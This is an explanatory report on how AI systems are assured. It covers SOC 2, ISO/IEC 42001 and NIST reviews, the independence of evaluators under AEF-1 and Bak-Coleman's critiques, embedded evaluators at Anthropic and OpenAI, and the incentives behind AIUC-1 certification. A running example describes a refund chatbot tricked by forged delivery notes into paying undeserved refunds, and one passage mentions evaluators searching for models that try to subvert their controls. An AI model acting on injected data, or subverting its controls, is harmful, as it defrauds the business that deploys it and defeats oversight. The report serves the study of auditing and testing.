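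The reviewer would also check in the change history that nobody approved their own change. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists this separation of duties among the points that the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, emphasised in 2022.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many reviews follow a published framework, and what a result means depends on the framework. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes the purpose of such a system as establishing policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001 covers roles, risk management and monitoring, among other things,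 and an outside body can certify that a company meets it.

The certificate states that the organisation runs such a management system within a defined scope. If the retailer's scope includes customer service, a reader can infer that the company has a process for assessing the refund assistant's risks. The certificate doesn't state that the assistant resists forged delivery notes, or even that anyone attacked it. The company can also omit some of the controls in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission. A careful buyer would therefore ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company chose and why.

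A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including their competence and impartiality. It applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001, though ICAEW cautions that people sometimes take it for a standard for all AI audits. ICAEW also points out that one person is unlikely to have all the technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit needs. For example, a reviewer who can't read the refund tool's code has to accept a developer's account of what the tool checks.

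NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary guidance that groups the work under four functions: govern, map (work out the context and the risks), measure and manage. The profile with twelve generative AI risks supplements it. The framework has no direct certification path, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A consultant can compare the retailer's practices with the framework and report the gaps, but the report is only that consultant's opinion of those practices. A claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" may mean even less, because a company can make it without any outside review. A buyer can't learn how the refund assistant behaves from either the report or the claim.

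### What SOC 2 covers, and whether it covers AI

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls at a company that provides services to other businesses, such as a cloud provider. According to Journal of Accountancy (2026), the AICPA's own publication, these reports are meant to give customers independent assurance that controls are suitably designed and operating effectively. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months.

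The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a clean report may cover none of the others.

The retailer sells to consumers, so it is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report than to commission one. If another company hosts its chatbot, that company's report could give the retailer evidence about who had access to the servers, but not about whether a customer can persuade the assistant to give a refund. Such reports also commonly list controls that the hosting company's clients have to operate, which here might include restricting who can edit the refund settings. If the retailer ignores these controls, it is less protected than the hosting company's clean report suggests.

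SOC 2 has no common set of AI controls. The AICPA writes criteria, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. The AICPA also publishes points of focus, which describe what to consider when deciding whether the controls meet a criterion. The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria (EY, 2022).

For now, companies and their auditors have to fit AI into this general framework, as Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists matters to consider, including the description of the system, the risk assessment and the audit team's competence in AI. One chatbot supplier's report may therefore include a control against prompt injection while another's has none, and both suppliers can truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report.

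In October 2026 the AICPA released a draft update to its SOC 2 criteria that adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The consultation closes on 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. The AICPA is also consulting on how companies should describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It is also piloting an AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wrote the AIUC-1 framework for AI agents, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

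The new points of focus would not be compulsory. A company's controls don't have to address every point, provided that they materially meet the criteria, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains. Wolf & Company therefore overstated the force of the 2022 points when it described them as new control requirements. A supplier could still get a clean report in 2028 without a specific control against prompt manipulation, if its auditor decided that other controls were enough.

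### Passing the review and failing the attack test

The refund assistant could have passed a governance review before its fix. The retailer could have produced all nine records, showing a properly approved limit, no unexplained changes and no large refund without staff approval. The limit worked as the company intended, but it only capped each payment. It didn't check whether the customer had returned the goods, so forged delivery notes still led to refunds for the $80 shoes, which cost less than the limit.

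A good reviewer might have noticed this, since judging a control's design means asking whether it deals with the risk. But reviewers tend to start from the risks the company has written down, and forged return records weren't on this retailer's list until an attacker thought of them.

A product can just as easily pass the attack test while the company fails the governance review. After the fix, the refund tool checks the warehouse's records before it pays, and the testers can't get any undeserved refunds. But suppose one developer can remove the check without telling anyone, nobody reads the logs, and the retailer has no plan for switching off the assistant. If the warehouse system slows down before Christmas and the developer disables the check to keep refunds moving, forged notes will work again, even though the retailer has a recent test report that lists no successful attacks.

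### Do governance reviews reward paperwork?

A common complaint is that companies can pass governance reviews by writing documents. Some evidence suggests that companies find writing documents easier than testing. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) reports a September survey of 261 compliance professionals and clients of ACA, which sells compliance services. Among firms that had adopted AI, 89% had policies on how employees use it and 66% had a governance committee or similar body. Only 38% of firms had a formal programme to test AI outputs, and 18% had an incident plan that covered AI. Most of the firms used AI only internally, so the figures are at best a rough guide to retailers with public chatbots.

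In the same survey, 81% of respondents agreed that their oversight matched the risk, but only 51% were confident that they could produce documents to show it at short notice. Some respondents may have overestimated their oversight, which a review would expose. Others, such as a small company with two careful engineers, may oversee AI well but keep poor records, and a review would mark them down for it.

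Commercial pressure can make reviews shallower. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants have warned that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce its quality and objectivity. Its article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's response, which is guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. KPMG adds that automated compliance tools are good at confirming settings on the systems they monitor, but that someone still has to make sure they monitor all the relevant ones. KPMG has an interest in saying this because it competes with cheaper and faster auditors, but the point still holds, because a tool connected only to the retailer's website can't detect that the mobile app has a $1,000 refund limit.

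The attack testers found the technical cause of the refund flaw, but not why the retailer had launched the tool in that state. A governance review can look for that reason. Perhaps a developer had connected the delivery note to the model as a minor change that needed no approval. If so, the same gap in the approval process could let customer reviews or photographs reach the model, and closing it would prevent flaws that no tester has found yet.

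A better argument is that readers can learn more about the future from reviews, though this involves a prediction. An attack result may no longer hold once the model or the prompt changes, while change records show what the retailer did after earlier changes. If the retailer skipped its tests after four of the last six model updates, a relying party has good reason to doubt that it will run them after the next one. Retesting after all six would be encouraging but would not guarantee that it will do so again. Neither ICAEW nor KPMG offers data on whether companies that pass these reviews suffer fewer successful attacks.

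On balance, the paperwork complaint is fair when a review relies on policies and interviews. It is much weaker when the reviewer works from payments, code history and other records that the business produces anyway. In ACA's survey, 60% of firms had people review AI outputs on an ongoing basis, and ACA warned that this can become a formality. For example, the retailer's policy says that staff must approve every refund above $100, but a reviewer who read a year of their decisions might find that they had refused only one request and spent about five seconds on each.

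## What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluator who finds that staff approve large refunds in five seconds has to report this to the company that hired them, which may not want to hear it. Whether the finding stays in the final report depends partly on the evaluator's independence. An evaluator is independent in fact if no tie or pressure sways their judgement, and independent in appearance if a sensible outsider who knew all the circumstances would believe that none does.

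An evaluator can be impartial without appearing to be, and the reverse. A tester whose sister manages the retailer's website might write an honest report, but an insurer would be right to discount it, because a reader can't always tell an honest report from one written out of loyalty. A firm with no visible ties might tone down a finding because it hopes for next year's contract, and nobody outside would notice.

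Relying parties can see only whether an evaluator appears independent, so most rules deal with appearance. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models, has a test for its own assessments. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes this test and doubts that METR and similar organisations would pass it. The test also relies on METR's own staff to imagine the reasonable outsider, which is an inherent weakness.

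### Five threats

Accountants have long dealt with this problem, since companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. The profession's international code of ethics sorts the threats into five types.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for an evaluator of the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The evaluator gains or loses by the result | The retailer provides more than half of the testing firm's income |
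| Self-review | The evaluator judges its own earlier work | The firm designed the input filter in spring and tests it in autumn |
| Advocacy | The evaluator promotes the client's cause | While the test is running, the firm helps the retailer argue for a lower insurance premium |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the evaluator too trusting | After testing four releases, the tester accepts the lead developer's word that customers can't edit delivery notes |
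| Intimidation | Pressure deters the evaluator from acting objectively | The retailer threatens to sue if the report rates the refund flaw as high |

One incident can involve several of these. The boss in Ren and colleagues' interviews intimidated his testers from inside the testing firm by hinting that they should let the defenders win, and he was presumably also thinking of future business.

A threat doesn't prove that anyone was biased. Accountants can remove its cause, add a safeguard or turn down the work. The firm that designed the filter, for example, could have another firm test it and still test the refund tool itself.

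### What certifiers may not do

Certification bodies are subject to some of the most detailed rules on independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the clauses on impartiality.

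Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, neither a certifier nor any organisation it controls can sell advice on management systems. A certifier also can't carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. If it has done one in the past, waiting at least two years before certifying that client is a recognised way to reduce the threat to impartiality. The same gap applies when an organisation related to the certifier has advised the client, and to individual staff who have done so. A certifier can't suggest that certification would be faster or cheaper for companies that use a particular consultant.

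ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) is more specific about AI. A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or recommend specific solutions for their AI systems. It also can't do their internal audits, even if these are called "inspections" or "assessments". It may still teach public courses that contain only generic information and point out during an audit that something could be improved.

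Suppose a certifier finds that nobody approved the retailer's temporary $500 refund limit. It can report the gap, but it can't recommend a particular approval system, because the following year it would be judging a process it had chosen itself.

These rules apply to bodies that certify management systems, not to firms that sell adversarial tests. The evaluator in the worked example told the retailer to make the refund tool check the warehouse's return record, and later tested whether the fix worked. A certifier couldn't have given a certification client that advice, but it is normal for a testing firm, and the retailer would get much less for its money without it. The retest does mean the firm is partly reviewing its own advice, though the payment record limits how much it could overstate the fix's success.

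The standards also require certifiers' staff to disclose any situation they know of that could create a conflict of interest. This would cover a job offer from the client, although job offers aren't mentioned in the clauses on impartiality. The rules on money are looser. A certifier must examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but the standard doesn't limit how much of that income may come from one client.

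### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

The nearest equivalent for evaluators of AI systems is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The Forum's members mostly work on the largest models, but little in the standard depends on the size of the system.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, co-developed AEF-1. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it requires. The main conditions are these:

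- The company that provides the system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. SecureBio also refuses any funding that depends on its results.
- The evaluator has enough access, computing power and time. At a minimum it can put any question it likes to the system, and ideally it can also examine the model's internals.
- The evaluator decides on the scope and methods and on how to present the results.
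- The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, and describes its methods in enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
- The evaluator can withhold dangerous or confidential details, but the developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Unlike the first condition, which is a prohibition, the fourth mostly requires disclosure. A tester who owns shares in the retailer could therefore meet it by disclosing them. Readers must then decide how much the shares matter, which an insurer's analyst may be able to do but a shopper can't.

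The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more when evaluators are "embedded", meaning that they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Several large developers promised in autumn 2026 to admit such evaluators. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern and that have no other significant commercial business with those companies. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering.

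### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1 and finds five gaps.

One AEF-1 checklist question covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman criticizes the checklist question, and his best example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks although that question didn't require it. His complaint still holds, because a less scrupulous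 evaluator could have left the talks out.

The second gap is that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals, who might benefit from a harsh report. OpenAI appointed the research company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter partly closes this gap by ruling out ownership by frontier AI companies in general, though it's unclear whether a minority stake would count.

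The third gap concerns relatives. AEF-1 deals with shares held by a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman opens with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister and then evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist would cover this case, but adding one looks like an easy fix.

The fourth gap, future access, is much harder to close. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation may soften its report to get invited back. No disclosure form can capture this pressure, because it can exist without anyone making a threat or even mentioning the subject. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure.

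The last objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A dispute over METR illustrates this. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim, and Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR takes no money from AI developers. This does not show that a donor influenced an assessment, but readers could judge better if evaluators published what they knew of their donors' holdings.

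Bak-Coleman's first article, which is more general than his second, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He wonders how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. That is a fair question about appearance, but the answer wouldn't show whether any particular report is wrong. The only response he reports is that people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. This led to his second article, published on 3 December 2026.

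### Are there enough experts for strict rules?

One argument for lenient rules is that few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them learned how by working at the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR struggles to hire enough researchers and worries that the number of people who can evaluate these systems independently is growing too slowly. A ban on anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would exclude many people who know how that developer's current systems work.

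That is a good argument against exclusion, but much of what Bak-Coleman asks for is disclosure. Requiring an evaluator to disclose a team member's recent job or pending job offer doesn't remove anyone from the team. He also cites an intermediate rule, used by two American heart associations, under which an expert with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to METR's team how OpenAI trains its models and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

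*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors, in either direction. These would shrink the pool of available auditors, and longer periods would shrink it more. OpenAI's protocols for the four organisations it admitted in November include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

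The shortage is a much weaker excuse for an LLM application. Sixteen firms took part in Singapore's 2025 pilot, and OWASP's directory has 39 entries under red teaming. The retailer can choose testers who have never worked for it and ask them not to take a job there for a year.

### Access and the right to publish

An evaluator isn't independent in any useful sense if the company being evaluated decides what the evaluator can see and report, even if the evaluator has no financial or personal ties to the company. If the company hands over only the logs it has selected, even an honest evaluator's conclusion depends on the company's choice of evidence.

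Control over publication can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the retailer hires four firms, each with a 30% chance of missing the forged delivery note. If their chances are independent, at least one firm will miss it with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

If the retailer can suppress the other reports, it is left with a clean one from a firm that has no conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Companies still choose their own evaluators, a practice that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes.

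Developers and evaluators spent much of autumn 2026 negotiating these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic settled on three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
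| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much as in tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. SecureBio is in the first tier, where the need for approval is hard to reconcile with its own principle that developers can't hide unfavourable findings. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

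OpenAI's terms are narrower in some respects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. The publication terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

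That last right is valuable because it lets readers take into account a restriction that would otherwise be hidden, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

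Employees also need to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

Evaluators also need some privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluator's independence or results if the company can watch the evaluation. For example, a retailer that hosts the test copy could read each forged delivery note as the tester tries it and block that exact wording before the test ends. The tester can guard against this by saving some attacks for the last day. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it never shares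 and checks whether models do worse on those than on the shared ones, a sign that the shared tasks have leaked into training.

Application testers rarely need to work in the client's office, so their terms can be simpler. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment in which the assessors fix the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any of the system's outputs, so they can't adjust the pass mark afterwards. The applicant supplies access and factual corrections but doesn't control the ratings or conclusions, and the fee doesn't depend on a favourable result.

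A contract for the refund test could set similar terms. The retailer could correct a wrong order number and ask the evaluator to keep the text of the forged note out of any public version, but it couldn't change the severity from high to medium. If the retailer quoted the report selectively in its advertising, the evaluator could publish a correction. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports describe the auditor, its access and the integrity of the process, among other things, so that readers can see whether terms like these applied.

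### How far does an evaluator rely on the company's word?

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the organisation.

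Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the paper was published, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and METR's work inside Anthropic is probably a step towards it. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

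The levels are meant for developers of the largest models, but the same distinction applies to the retailer. At the low end, an evaluator attacks the test copy and accepts the retailer's assurance that it matches the live assistant. A more demanding evaluator would itself export the live configuration, choose which logs to read and interview staff without their manager present. To rule out deception, the evaluator would have to show that nobody had prepared a safer copy for the test or deleted records of earlier fraud. That is difficult even at a shop, though the payment provider's records would help because the retailer can't edit them.

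A high level of assurance requires more than independence. Deep access doesn't make an evaluator independent, since the retailer's own developers have better access than any outsider will get.

The paper's author list includes people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the company behind AIUC-1, several of which could gain work if audits became routine. Conrad Stosz, also on the list, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Transluce is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors under a six-week pilot, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. So some of the people writing the rules on evaluators' independence work for evaluators that those rules will apply to. That may be hard to avoid in a small field, but it is a reason to take outside critics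 such as Bak-Coleman seriously.

### Who controls what the test runs on?

Before any checklist, Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator could carry on if others withdrew their support. They define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and communicate their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. Evaluators must also be able, in practice, to run and repeat their tests and to continue their work over time.

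The PAAI framework has four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the resources that the test runs on. Access concerns the terms on which others provide those resources, and adequacy concerns whether the resources are good enough for the purpose.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found three recurring patterns. In "extractive collaboration", African researchers contributed data, labour or limited design work to evaluations whose resources others controlled. In "dependent innovation", they led the design but couldn't run or sustain the evaluation without someone else's resources. In "constrained independence", they had authority over the design and at least part of the infrastructure,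 but lacked the means to expand or continue. Evaluators with authority over design but not infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

The researchers also looked at three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, to see whether the pattern was limited to Africa. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. The evidence comes from the published records of a few projects, and those records may omit work that people did, so "never" is a strong word. But the distinction is useful beyond these cases. METR, for instance, refuses developers' money but accepts substantial free use of their models for testing. Under PAAI, credits from a provider count as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them, whereas a philanthropic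 grant counts as the evaluator's own.

In the refund test, the evaluator has design authority because it invented the forged warehouse entry and chose how often to try it. The retailer has nearly all the infrastructure authority. It owns the copy of the assistant, the logs and the test accounts, and it could close them on the fifth day, just as the attacks begin to work. The evaluator could keep its own record of every conversation and ask for a contract that guarantees access until a fixed date and the right to run the same attacks again after the next release. Even then, a developer that neither of them controls would still own the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of such models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, so a tester with the retailer's permission could still have lost its account with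 the developer.

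## What happens when the evaluator also sells other services?

If the firm that found the forged delivery notes also sold an input filter, it would have a reason to report as many injections as it could, rate them as severe and recommend a filter. The retailer could check some of this by reproducing the findings and looking for the refunds in the payment service's records. It would be harder to judge whether the firm had recommended the right fix. The retailer closed the flaw by adding a check to the refund tool's code. A filter might have blocked the wording that the testers used, but the tool would still have paid out on any note that got past it.

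Once the retailer buys the filter, the incentive reverses, because the firm is now testing its own product and each new injection it finds reflects badly on it. This self-review threat is the more dangerous bias, because readers can check the findings in the report but not those the tester left out or never looked for.

An evaluator that also writes the standard can require products or services that it sells. If a model developer or security vendor owns the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to judge its parent company's products leniently and competing products harshly.

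### Who does what in AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines several of these roles. Rune Kvist, previously at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, previously at METR, launched it publicly in July 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it offered a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability insurance. Its $15 million of seed funding included money from an Anthropic co-founder, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

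An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, not the whole company. AIUC submitted the July 2026 release with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That release has 51 requirements in force, some of them optional, in six domains (data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society). Many call for documents, such as a plan for handling harmful outputs, and others for technical controls, such as limits on what tools can do. Six call for outside testing at least every three months, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, replies outside the agent's purpose, other risks specific to the agent, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls.

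AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The company being evaluated would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that refunds have rate or value limits, and that every tool call is logged. Human approval is a supplementary control. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The refund assistant's $100 limit and its logs could have met much of the documentation requirement before the fix, so catching the flaw would have depended on a tester thinking to forge a delivery note.

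Dattani said in *The Trust Gap in AI*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, that companies often need six months to prepare for certification. The certification itself takes about eight weeks, and AIUC spends the first four on technical tests. His colleague David Meyer said the team lists scenarios that combine a risk, such as leaked data, with a type of attack, such as an encoded prompt. It estimates how often the agent would meet each scenario in production and runs enough prompts for a statistically significant result. Auditors then examine the policies, code and configuration. The certificate lasts a year, and the company receives a report of about 100 pages, to which AIUC adds the results of a retest every quarter.

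That significance applies only to the attacks that AIUC chooses. In the *Underwriting Superintelligence* episode of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked about the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tested. Kvist replied that AIUC runs a few rounds of attacks in each audit, and that when to stop is a judgement call that depends on how much assurance the market will pay for.

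AIUC originally did the audits itself, but Dattani says it is now handing over some of the work. Schellman became the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls. Mindgard, which sells testing software, says the auditor is responsible for the attack tests, but AIUC says in its filing that it conducts them.

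| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with a consortium that had about 250 members by mid-2026 |
| Find gaps before the audit and help close them | AIUC and, increasingly, outside service firms |
| Run the attack tests | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors and check the quality of their work | AIUC |
| Audit policies, code and configuration | Accredited firms such as Schellman |
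| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange and price the insurance | AIUC, with partner insurers |
| Pay claims | The partner insurers |

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says that Schellman acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, and so has no conflict of interest. But the same page says that AIUC's team finds a client's gaps, helps to close them and then runs the tests. Dattani described a customer with two or three employees that needed hands-on help to put the required security measures in place. A body that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't give its client that help.

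### The critics' case

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data flows belong to it. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Outside accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, but AIUC accredits its auditors itself.

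Zeltser is most concerned about AIUC's incentives, because it writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC makes the standard stricter, fewer companies may apply. If it fails an agent it helped prepare, it admits that its help fell short, and it may also lose a certification fee and an insurance customer. Mindgard adds that AIUC has not published a procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test. AIUC therefore has a lot of discretion over whether a paying client keeps its certificate.

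The consortium is meant to hold AIUC to account. Its members include security leaders at large companies, who benefit from a strict standard because they buy agents. But Dattani has said that companies that build commercial safeguards also help shape the requirements, and the standard includes a requirement for real-time input filtering with automated moderation tools. Such filters may be worth having, but companies that sell them have a financial interest in deciding that everyone needs one.

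The critics' case is about appearance and incentives, and none of them has shown that AIUC passed an agent it should have failed. Zeltser still advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, that assessors' conflicts of interest should be transparent, and that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence.

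### Does the insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Kvist argues that credit rating agencies had little to lose except trust when highly rated bonds failed, while AIUC loses money if certified agents cause insured losses. He also points out that insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical products, because they were paying for the fires.

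That precedent fits AIUC imperfectly, because the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories paid the claims themselves, while AIUC's partner insurers issue the policies and bear the losses. Dattani described AIUC as a managing general agent, which arranges and prices insurance on behalf of insurers. He said the insurers' payments to AIUC would depend on their profit from the policies, so AIUC would earn much less, or nothing, after large losses.

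The amount of income AIUC would lose depends on the contract. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, says that AIUC earns commission on the premiums, possibly with an extra commission if losses stay low. The ordinary commission rewards AIUC for selling more policies, whether or not the agents are safe. Only the extra commission would reward careful testing. Neither Dattani nor the newsletter says what share of AIUC's commission comes from each type.

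Certification fees, however, give AIUC a reason to be lenient. Kvist confirmed that clients pay between five and six figures a year. Suppose that AIUC has 100 insured clients and earns a bonus of $5,000 per policy, or $500,000 in all, if total losses stay low. Suppose also that a weak applicant would bring in a $100,000 fee and $10,000 in ordinary commission. If certifying that applicant raises the chance of losing the whole bonus by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $50,000, less than half of the $110,000 AIUC gains. Rejecting the applicant would be more profitable only if the chance rose by more than 22 points. These figures are invented, and a larger bonus or a smaller fee could reverse the result. They also leave out Kvist's other point, that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and put it out of business. That threat may matter more than the commission, but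 it depends on the losses occurring and the insurers blaming the testing.

Insurance claims may arrive too late to expose lax testing. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, took out the first policy backed by AIUC-1 in February 2026, so there is less than a year of claims to learn from. Even with a longer record, lax testing would be slow to show up in claims. If 2% of insured clients make a claim each year, a group of 30 has about a 55% chance of a year without any. If careless testing doubled the rate to 4%, that chance would still be about 29%.

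This problem is worse if AIUC's own sales argument is right. Dattani says insurers can't rely on past losses, because three years of data about one generation of AI wouldn't help them insure the next. By the time a claim in 2028 reveals a weakness in AIUC's tests, AIUC may have already replaced those tests, and nobody may be using the agent any more. Some losses, such as undeserved refunds, would show up in the accounts within weeks, but a lawsuit over a leaked customer database could take years.

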